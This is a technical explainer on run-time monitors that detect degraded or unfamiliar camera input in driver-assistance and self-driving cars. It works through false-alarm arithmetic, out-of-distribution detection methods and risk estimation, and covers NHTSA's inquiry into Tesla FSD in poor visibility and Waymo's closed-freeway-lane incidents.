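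A learned monitor has the weaknesses of any learned component, including gaps in its training data. SwRI, a research institute in Texas, trained networks on 5,285 images, apparently from roadside cameras, to distinguish clear from poor visibility, and they were about 91 percent accurate. Dust storms were too rare for SwRI to collect enough training images of them.

If poor visibility were rare, a monitor in a car that was 91 percent accurate would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor in 1 percent of frames and the network is right 91 percent of the time in both poor and clear conditions. In 10,000 frames, it would correctly flag 91 of the 100 poor ones and wrongly flag 891 of the 9,900 clear ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

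Comparing sensors gives evidence that a single camera can't. A Google patent application (Zhu, 2014) describes software that looks for laser points that don't belong to any tracked object. A scatter of such points in midair may be spray, fog or snow, so the software treats it as a sign of weather and checks whether the radar and camera data agree. A car with only cameras can compare them with one another. This works well for dirt on one lens, but fog affects every camera at once.

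The most useful output may be an estimate of how far the sensor can currently see. A planner can compare an estimate of 40 meters with the car's stopping distance, whereas a score of "0.7 degraded" has no obvious meaning for it. *Sensor Visibility Estimation* (2026), a patent application from NVIDIA, describes networks that estimate this distance, so that the car relies on the sensor for fewer tasks as the distance shrinks.

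### False alarms and late warnings

A monitor that acted on every flagged frame would go off too often, so designers usually require the flag to persist. How much delay this adds depends on how the errors are spread over time, as it did for missed detections. Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clear ones. These errors could be independent, or they could cluster because a white truck or a stretch of wet, shining road stays in view, so that after each false flag the next frame is also wrongly flagged with probability 0.9.

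| Flagged frames required in a row | Added delay | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 356 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.04 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | Almost none | 14 |
| 35 | 3.4 s | Almost none | 1 |

Waiting for a third frame nearly solves the false-alarm problem if errors are independent from one frame to the next. When errors last across frames, the monitor has to wait 3.4 seconds to get down to one false alarm an hour, and even that rate is more than most drivers would tolerate.

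Suppose a car with this monitor enters a dust cloud at 100 km/h, with a stopped vehicle 120 meters inside it. At constant speed, the car would reach the vehicle in 4.3 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 55 meters, so the brakes must act within 2.3 seconds. If the monitor flags every frame from the edge of the cloud and needs ten flagged frames to sound the alarm, it does so after 0.9 seconds, and the driver has 1.4 seconds to look up, understand and brake. If it needs 35, the alarm sounds 0.9 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop in time, even though the monitor classified every frame correctly.

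Raising the threshold on the classifier's score has a similar effect. It reduces false alarms, but it also delays the correct alarm when fog thickens gradually. A better classifier makes this tradeoff less severe, and so does using different thresholds for different responses, because the consequences of a false alarm vary so much from one response to another.

Running the wipers, spraying the lens or switching on a defogger has almost no downside, so the car can do it on weak evidence. In its 2026 request to Tesla, NHTSA did not count as "reduced visibility" anything a car can clear with such measures, for instance wipers, headlights or a change of exposure. Slowing down is more disruptive, since it annoys passengers and may surprise the driver behind, but it's easy to reverse and leaves more time for every later step. A warning works only if it comes early enough and drivers haven't learned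 to ignore it. Disengaging is the most drastic response because the driver has to take over, with no reason to expect it if the alarm is false, or when the road is hard to see if the alarm is correct. The section on fallback maneuvers covers how long people take to resume control.

Tesla has also added a milder step, in which the car can check more strictly that the driver is paying attention when camera visibility is poor, according to the release notes in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands the rollout of FSD v14.2.2.4 (2025.45.9)*. The same update warns owners about residue on the inside of the windshield in front of the camera, which has to be cleaned at a service visit. Stricter attention checks are a sensible response to weak evidence of a camera problem, because a false alarm only makes the driver watch the road more closely for a while.

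### What NHTSA found in Tesla's crashes

Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a driver assistance system. It relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead. Tesla's cars also used radar until mid-2021, when the company began moving to cameras alone. It developed a system to detect camera degradation to go with the change.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in which Teslas with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system. It broadly described the suspected problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

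On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It had also narrowed the suspected defect to the system's failure to recognize a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, so a camera that can't see through dust would not by itself be the defect.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Something similar to the vanishing lead car that Ganiuly and colleagues simulated has therefore happened on real roads, though NHTSA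 has not published how long the gaps in detection lasted.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report of the crash on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded that if the cars had had this update, it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had concerns about both the original and updated versions. It was also looking into six later incidents that might be related.

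These findings are serious but preliminary. NHTSA has written that the data "raise concerns", but it has not determined that the cars have a defect. Nine crashes also aren't enough to calculate how often the monitor fails. A timely warning that prevents a crash doesn't produce a crash report, so the monitor's successes are mostly missing from the file. Some crashes may be missing too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

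### What NHTSA has only asked

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. They show which facts the agency considers necessary to judge a degradation monitor, but they are not evidence that Tesla's monitor works poorly.

The most detailed concern timing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla to break the process into separate intervals for every condition in which FSD hands over control:

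- from the moment an obscured area comes into view until the system recognizes it
- from recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until disengagement

In the dust cloud example, the first and third of these intervals determine whether the driver can do anything. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognize at all. In those conditions, the first interval never ends, so a faster alert would not help. The agency also requests the distances at which the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which would show how much each condition reduces their range.

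NHTSA also wants counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of Tesla's monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with the classification thresholds and the number of training images that show fog, glare or airborne dust. An engineer could use these figures to check for gaps like the missing dust storms at SwRI and for base-rate problems like the one calculated above. They still wouldn't be enough to predict false alarms per hour, because counts of single images don't show how errors cluster in time.

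A separate request concerns the tradeoff between false alarms and late warnings. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections, and the braking they cause, in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the rate of missed detections. On the same day, NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into sudden deceleration because it had found little demonstrated hazard, as reported in Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That inquiry was not specifically about visibility. Still, if Tesla raised its thresholds to avoid false braking, it may have reduced a fairly minor hazard while increasing a much greater one.

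According to the letter, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. The change may be justified, since drivers learn to ignore a loud alarm that is usually false. But drivers can notice a silent yellow message only if they are looking at the screen, and the driver who most needs the warning may be looking at neither the screen nor the road. No public evidence connects the change to any of the nine crashes.

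### Tesla's position

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes and feds want* (2024). This matches the definition of Level 2, in which the driver is the fallback whether or not a warning sounds. Arguably, anyone watching the road can also see fog without a warning.

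A driver who sees the fog still can't tell how much contrast the camera has left. In glare, the driver's view and the camera's can differ completely, because only the driver has a sun visor. In its July letter, NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one of them, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and a driver who believed that would have little reason to take over in a dust cloud.

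Tesla also says it has eliminated the degradation from glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the version that closed the preliminary evaluation, cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla credited a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting". The term suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw measurements instead of an image processed for human eyes. Raw data could well help with stray light. In the example of the coat, it would preserve the difference between 480 and 440 units, which ordinary processing might compress away. But raw data can't restore a region where every element has reached its ceiling, and a shorter exposure that avoids the ceiling makes the shaded pedestrian noisier. Tesla's claim is therefore a strong one, and it covers only glare, while the crashes also involved fog and dust.

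It's also unclear how new the capability was. According to the 2022 release notes in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla owners test FSD Beta 10.69.25 during the cold Christmas holidays*, Tesla had already moved its object detection to "photon count video streams", with an emphasis on low visibility, before the fatal crash. The 2025 version may be a substantial improvement. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of it, test results and a list of the cars that have it. The agency has also asked whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

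Musk justified removing radar by arguing that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than signal. He made this argument in messages to the editor of Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, but conceded that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes the exchange. His argument could be right on average across all driving but wrong in fog and dust, which make up a small share of driving time and degrade cameras severely but radar only slightly.

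Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek expects it to show that Tesla knew radar caught hazards that cameras missed. The document isn't public, and its title is weak evidence that Tesla knew this.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time to answer the request about false detections, saying it needed to compile the studies behind its changes. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for that answer to September 23. The public may never see the figures. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve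 their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later set of answers has no public version.

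## Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A perception network can perform badly on a sharp, well-exposed image because its training data contained nothing similar. An image of a horse trailer lying on its side, for example, would pass every check for glare, fog and dirt. To catch such cases, a run-time monitor has to compare the image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, but they use the term for several different problems, and a monitor that solves one may be of little use for another.

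### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x), the relation between an image and its correct label, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. A pedestrian looks different in the dark, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". Covariate shift can also come from weather, a worn camera mounting that vibrates more than it used to, or a training set that lacks scenes too dangerous to collect.

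A single input can also be unusual in ordinary conditions, like the overturned trailer on a sunny afternoon. If the object belongs to none of the network's classes, any label the network assigns will be wrong.

Finally, the network may be wrong about an image whether or not it is unusual. Such errors are specific to the network, since another one trained on the same images would probably make different mistakes.

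Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences with a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. The training data may cover a third sign well, but the network may have failed to learn it because of how its developers set up the training. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. It will probably accept the third sign, because that sign resembles signs in the training data.

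### Why a perfect detector would still miss errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong task. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect safety monitor would accept every input the perception model gets right and reject every input it gets wrong. A perfect out-of-distribution detector instead rejects every input that differs from the training data. It therefore discards correct answers on unfamiliar inputs, so the car loses information it could have used. It also accepts wrong answers on familiar inputs, which is dangerous.

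The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs step by step and measured how often a network still classified them correctly. Accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4 percent at the mildest step, then to 55.2 and 37.9 percent. No step in this series marks where the images become out-of-distribution. One could call a set of images out-of-distribution once accuracy on it drops below a chosen level, which is a clear definition but can't be used to classify a single frame.

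To measure how much the mismatch matters, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which set each image came from. They paired each of three collections of ordinary photographs with nine kinds of unfamiliar images, including new objects, brightened or blurred pictures, and images altered on purpose to fool a network. They tested each pairing on two network designs, for a total of 54 tests. Even for new objects, where the detector should do best, it caught less than 93 percent of the network's errors in the median test. It caught fewer errors on the altered images and also rejected many correct answers there.

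As a rough calculation, suppose the network classifies 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 strongly brightened ones at their reported accuracies of 93.7 and 55.2 percent. It makes 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the brightened ones. The perfect detector rejects all the brightened images, which catches 88 percent of the errors but also discards 5,520 correct answers.

On the road, unfamiliar frames would be much rarer than that. If they made up 1 percent of 10,000 frames, the same network would make about 624 errors on familiar frames and 45 on unfamiliar ones, and the perfect detector would catch only 7 percent of all errors. A production perception system should make far fewer errors in familiar conditions than this network did, so the detector would catch a larger share of its errors. Even so, a high score at spotting unfamiliar images is weak evidence of safety, because many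 errors can occur on familiar ones.

There is still a reasonable case for out-of-distribution detection. Before release, developers can measure how often a network errs in familiar conditions and design the rest of the car around that rate, but they have no such figure for conditions they never tested. Hodge and colleagues make the related point that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the operational design domain. On this view, the monitor should signal when the test results no longer apply, and something else has to deal with errors in familiar conditions. Guérin and colleagues don't reject the methods either, but they want researchers to score monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch, while keeping unfamiliar images in the tests.

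### Confidence and energy scores

Nearly all monitors reduce an input to a single number and raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. The cheapest ones use numbers the network has already computed. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The simplest monitor takes the highest of these probabilities and raises an alarm when it is low. The conversion discards information, however, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 5 for "pedestrian" and "background" give a pedestrian probability of 99.3 percent, and so do logits of 2 and −3, although the network responded much more weakly in that case. The energy score keeps the difference:

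E = −log Σ e^(z_j)

It is about −10 for the stronger response and −2 for the weaker one, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

Both scores take almost no extra computing time. Their typical failure is the confident error described earlier, where an input far from the training data produces very large logits. The energy score doesn't solve this, since large logits also make an input look familiar. ReAct clips the highest values in the network's last layer to limit the effect, and it helped both scores catch errors in tests by Guérin and colleagues.

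An object detector assigns each score to a box, so when it misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no box to score. A monitor that relies on these scores is therefore better at flagging doubtful detections than at finding missed objects.

### Distance in feature space

Inside the network, each layer turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features, so a monitor can store what the training images looked like at some layer and measure how far a new image lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

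D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the feature list for the new image, μ is the average for the training images of one class, and Σ is a matrix that describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The monitor computes the distance to each class and keeps the smallest. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another has 0.1, a deviation of 1 counts for far more in the second feature, where it is ten standard deviations instead of half of one.

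With 512 features, the calculation takes roughly 260,000 multiplications per class. This is small compared with the billions a large vision network needs for one image, but the total grows if the monitor checks every object separately.

A simpler variant, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each feature over the training images and rejects anything outside those ranges. One strange training image can widen a range so much that the monitor accepts almost anything. Guérin and colleagues found that a network had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, many of them outliers of this kind. Leaving such images out when fitting the monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain was consistent across the 54 tests.

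Distance methods fail when the network's features leave out whatever makes the input unusual. A network trained to tell cars from pedestrians doesn't need to represent whether a car is upside down, and if it doesn't, its features for an overturned car will be close to those for ordinary cars. Changes in weather are easier to detect. Guérin and colleagues mention a 2018 study that used feature distances to separate sunny driving images from rainy and snowy ones. However, a monitor that recognizes a change in the weather doesn't necessarily find the frames on which perception fails.

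### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary driving scenes, it should rebuild similar scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n pixel values of the original, x, and those of the rebuilt image, x̂:

(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

This method needs no labels or access to the perception network, but the car has to run an additional network on every frame. The method also gives the same score whichever perception network the car uses, so the score can't reflect the weaknesses of a particular one.

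The score depends on how hard an image is to compress as well as how unusual it is. Fog removes detail, so an autoencoder may rebuild a foggy street more accurately than a clear one full of signs and parked bicycles, even if its training data contained no fog. Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Confidence* that autoencoders often struggle with lidar data, which consist of many scattered points.

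### Ensembles and dropout

Another approach is to train several networks on the same task, with different random starting values, and to measure how much they disagree. If M networks give a pedestrian probabilities p₁ to p_M with average p̄, the score is the variance:

(1/M) · Σ (p_m − p̄)²

If five networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32). If all five give 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The main attraction of using several networks is that their outputs distinguish these two cases, which a single network's output can't do.

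Ensembles require a lot of computation, and Kumar and colleagues consider them too demanding for real-time use. If one network takes 40 milliseconds per frame, running five in sequence takes 200, but a camera running at ten frames a second allows only 100. Dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. This saves memory and training time but still needs repeated runs.

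Networks trained on the same images also tend to miss the same things. If the training set contained no overturned trailers, all five networks may give "obstacle" a probability of 0.05, and the monitor will report perfect agreement. The stop sign in the 25 mph road test was a similar case, since the perception outputs agreed that there was no sign.

### Learned failure predictors

None of these methods needs examples of the network's mistakes. A learned failure predictor does. Developers run the perception network on labeled images, record where it was right and wrong, and train a second model to predict the difference. In its simplest form the predictor uses the features h that the perception network has already computed:

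r(x) = σ(w·h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of an error. This version takes a few hundred multiplications, while a predictor that works from the raw image requires running a full additional network.

Such a predictor targets what Guérin and colleagues want a monitor to find, but it needs enough errors to learn from. A network that gets only 127 of 50,000 training images wrong provides very few, and they may not resemble its errors on new roads. Developers therefore have to collect errors from data the network did not train on. Even then, because the predictor is also a learned model, its estimate may be as unreliable as the output it checks in conditions missing from both models' training data.

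Published rankings alone are not enough to pick the best of these methods. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, four based on logits and two on features, and the ranking changed with the task. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out when the task was to spot unfamiliar images. A simple version of it still missed about a quarter of the errors on average, and about a third of the answers it rejected were correct. All the tests used small photographs with one object each, so the numbers don't carry over to a busy street.

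### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set a threshold by running the monitor on data not used in training. With 10,000 frames of ordinary driving, they can sort the scores from lowest to highest and place the threshold just above the 9,900th. About 1 percent of ordinary frames will then trigger an alarm, as long as future driving resembles the sample. The frames should come from many different trips, because 10,000 consecutive frames at ten per second cover less than 17 minutes of driving.

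This method fixes the false-alarm rate and leaves open how many real problems the monitor will catch. If engineers also have examples of inputs that the monitor ought to reject, they can weigh the two against each other. Kumar and colleagues choose the threshold τ that maximizes

TPR(τ) − FPR(τ)

where TPR is the share of bad inputs the monitor rejects and FPR the share of good inputs it rejects. The rule gives both shares equal weight, which suits a test set with similar numbers of good and bad inputs better than it suits a road. Suppose one threshold catches 95 percent of bad frames and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones, while a stricter one catches 80 percent and wrongly rejects 0.1 percent. The rule prefers the former, 0.90 to 0.80. At ten frames a second in ordinary driving, that choice produces 1,800 false alarms an hour instead of 36.

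Kumar and colleagues tested their method on two collections of photographs and one of three-dimensional objects, to which they added simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur. (The method also uses conformal prediction, which the section on safety margins explains.) As the simulated weather got worse, the share of inputs that the system rejected without giving an answer rose from 13.5 to 63.4 percent. The system should reject more inputs in worse conditions, but a car that rejects most of its camera frames needs another way to perceive the road.

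They also report an AUC of 0.993 to 0.995. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 would be perfect. During calibration, their score is −log p(y), where y is the correct label. When a network is wrong, it nearly always gives the correct label a low probability, so this score separates right answers from wrong ones almost automatically. A car on the road doesn't have the correct label, and the published rule for new inputs doesn't make clear which label to use instead. If the AUC was computed with the correct labels, it overstates what a monitor in a car could achieve.

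### False alarms at ten frames a second

At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of frames produces 360 false flags an hour. If the car responded only after five flagged frames in a row, and errors were independent from frame to frame, a false alarm would occur about once in 32 years of continuous driving.

If errors persist as assumed for the degraded-camera monitor, about 24 false alarms an hour would get through the filter. An unfamiliar truck that stays ahead of the car for a minute would cause a false alarm with any filter short enough to be useful.

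The filter also delays correct alarms by up to half a second, which is longer than the 0.31 seconds to spare in the stopping example. The delay grows if the monitor misses some unfamiliar frames. If it has an 80 percent chance of flagging each unfamiliar frame, independently of the others, getting five flags in a row takes ten frames on average, or about a second.

Slow filters are much better at detecting a shift in conditions than a single strange object. In one minute of ordinary driving, this monitor should flag about 6 of 600 frames. If it flags 60, conditions have probably changed, even allowing for flags that come in clusters. A car can take a minute to decide that it has left its operational design domain and should slow down or get off the road, but it must react much sooner to a trailer lying in the lane. It therefore needs separate rules for the two cases.

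### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

On November 5, 2026, three driverless robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. The DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states too.

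The available evidence only partly shows whether the cars recognized the closures, and the clearest of it concerns earlier incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, covers two groups of these. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, and Waymo wrote that they "did not recognize" the signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo wrote that these cars had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone.

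That "and/or" leaves two explanations open. If perception failed to recognize the zone, a monitor that caught the error might have helped. If the cars recognized the zone but the planner ranked another hazard higher, perception worked correctly and a monitor for unfamiliar images would not have helped. Even a perception failure might not have involved an unfamiliar input. Cones and closure signs are common on American roads, and it would be surprising if Waymo's training data lacked them. The cars may well have made errors on familiar objects, which is the case that Guérin and colleagues warn about.

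Waymo's June remedy addressed both explanations. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when the system detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of construction zones planned in advance, which doesn't require the car to recognize anything at the scene.

Every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the update by June 29. Waymo still counted eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company released another update on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

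Wilkins also quotes a description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the quote to the DMV but links it to the November recall notice. The wording suggests that recognition played some part in the autumn incidents, but it doesn't establish what each car detected or whether the three cars on Route 101 failed for the same reason as those in May.

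Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. On November 19, it filed a recall over them covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. In the meantime, Waymo has kept its cars off freeways. This removes those roads from the operational design domain, so the cars don't need to recognize closed freeway lanes.

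## Judging in real time whether a perception error endangers the car

When a monitor correctly reports that the detector can't be trusted on the current image, the car still has to decide whether to brake. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, illustrate the problem with a delivery drone. A collision is unlikely if the drone's detector misses an unfamiliar species of bird far away, but the drone may crash if it misses a nearby tree. The detector's internals can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the difference depends on where the drone is flying. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should judge the competence of the whole system, including planning and control, and not just the accuracy of one model.

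They ask whether a monitor can predict in real time that the system will perform poorly, using everything on board, including sensors that the suspect model ignores. They also ask how the system should act while this is uncertain. A moving vehicle can't wait for certainty, since holding its speed is also a decision. The fallback can be dangerous too, for instance if a drone with impaired sensing lands on a busy road.

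Learned failure predictors can also cover the whole system. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) trained classifiers on recorded disengagements, in which a human had to take over. The classifiers predicted disengagements with 85.1 percent accuracy from image sequences, 79.6 percent from planned paths, and 78.8 percent from the car's own state, such as speed and steering angle. Combining all three gave 89.1 percent. The combination still predicted over 86 percent of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate just under 15 percent. At that rate, a classifier that judged ordinary driving in consecutive ten-second stretches would raise about 54 false alarms an hour. It also wouldn't identify the error, so its warning wouldn't be enough for the car to choose a response.

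### Checking modules against each other and over time

Consistency checks give more specific information. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a car whose radar reports an obstacle ahead while its camera detector reports none. Software that gives more weight to the camera may discard the radar detection as a ghost and report an empty road to the planner. A monitor that compares these intermediate results can detect the contradiction, but it needs further evidence, such as whether the radar detection has moved plausibly from frame to frame, to determine which sensor is wrong.

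Checks over time work similarly. Software can predict from earlier frames what the scene should look like now and compare the prediction with the perception system's output. Engineers can also write rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and duration. A rule might require that a car detected in one frame still be there in the next unless it has left the field of view. Such a rule would probably have flagged the vanishing lead car in the simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues. In the Tempe crash, a limit on how often an object may change class could have raised an alarm more than two seconds before impact, because Uber's software kept switching the object's class between "vehicle" and "other".

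Like ensembles, these checks can't catch an error that all the compared outputs share. They also flag many disagreements that don't matter. Antonante and colleagues note that perception failures are too frequent for a car to perform a safety maneuver after each one.

### How much a suspected error adds to the risk

The monitor estimates how dangerous the error would be if the car followed its current plan. Once a fault detector has identified the suspect module, the monitor builds an alternative scene, for example one that includes an obstacle only the radar detected. A prediction network then generates many possible futures for both the original scene and the alternative, assuming the car follows its plan. Each future gets a score that rises as the car comes closer to hitting something.

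Let A be the cost of a future in the perceived scene and B the cost in the alternative scene. The monitor estimates

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

which is the probability that the alternative scene is dangerous when the perceived one is not. It sets the threshold θ so that a share p of the futures in the perceived scene cost no more than θ. This makes the measure relative. If a correctly detected car cuts in front while the system underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist, the situation is risky, but the error adds almost nothing to the risk and R stays low.

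The monitor samples the two scenes separately, so it can calculate only a lower bound on R. If a share v of the alternative futures have a cost of at most θ, then R is at least 1 − v/p. Suppose p is 0.99 and the car is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that the camera missed. If only 5 percent of the futures that include the missed car have a cost of at most θ, the lower bound is about 0.95. This exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.9, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the missed car is instead parked across the street, v might be 95 percent. The lower bound is then about 0.04, and the car drives on.

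Antonante and colleagues tested this in 100 simulated scenarios based on nuPlan, a dataset of recorded drives. They injected missed objects, ghost objects, wrong speeds and other errors, and 24 of the scenarios ended in a collision. With its best settings, the monitor raised an alarm in 22 of those and in 5 of the 76 harmless ones. A more cautious method, which assumes that everyone on the road may steer toward a collision, raised an alarm in 23 of the collisions but also in 71 of the harmless scenarios. The risk estimate gave a median warning time of 3.0 seconds. It took 0.29 seconds on average to compute on a powerful desktop computer, nearly all of the 0.31 seconds that the car in the stopping example had to spare.

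The test assumed a nearly perfect fault detector. The alternative scenes came from the simulator's true list of objects with a little noise added. On the road, the monitor would have to build them from the sensor data, and they would leave out the pedestrian if no module had detected her.

The statistical guarantee is also weaker than it appears. The method allows for sampling error, which is 3.9 percentage points with the 1,000 samples used per scene. At p = 0.99, the published formula then requires a cost that 102.9 percent of futures stay below, which is impossible. The best results therefore seem to rely on an approximation that the proof does not cover. Restoring the guarantee at this setting would take about 15,000 samples per scene and more computing time.

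### Predicting collisions from a planner's internal signals

Some newer systems use an end-to-end planner, which learns perception, prediction and planning together and turns camera images into a planned path. The planner represents each road user, and the plan itself, as a list of numbers called a token. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) left the planner unchanged and trained a small network called RiskMonitor to predict from these tokens whether the plan leads to a collision. The correct answers came from recorded drives, which show where every road user went next.

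RiskMonitor-T reads only the tokens, while RiskMonitor-G also reads the planner's predictions of where each road user will be relative to the car's planned path. A "collision" here is any plan that would bring the car within 1 meter of a road user in the next three seconds, so it includes close passes. Between 7.4 and 8.1 percent of plans met this definition in the 150 nuScenes scenes that Xiong and colleagues used for testing.

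Across four planners, only 10.6 to 20.7 percent of these collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. In 71 to 85 percent, the planner had detected the object but mispredicted its movement or planned badly around it. The rest involved objects such as debris, which the dataset's detection benchmark doesn't cover. A monitor that checked only for undetected objects would therefore have missed most of the dangerous plans. The breakdown depends somewhat on what counts as a detection. One planner, GenAD, labels trucks and buses as cars, and counting those labels as misses would raise its share of collisions with undetected objects to 32.4 percent.

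The next table gives the share of collisions that each version caught when 10 percent of harmless plans also triggered an alarm.

| Planner | Undetected objects, RiskMonitor-T | Undetected objects, RiskMonitor-G | Detected objects, RiskMonitor-T | Detected objects, RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 12.5% | 17.5% | 56.9% | 78.8% |
| VAD | 42.7% | 75.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| GenAD | 48.3% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 77.0% |
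| SparseDrive | 51.7% | 77.6% | 64.5% | 72.9% |

RiskMonitor-G's lead is statistically significant on all four planners for detected objects, but none of the differences in this table are significant for undetected objects.

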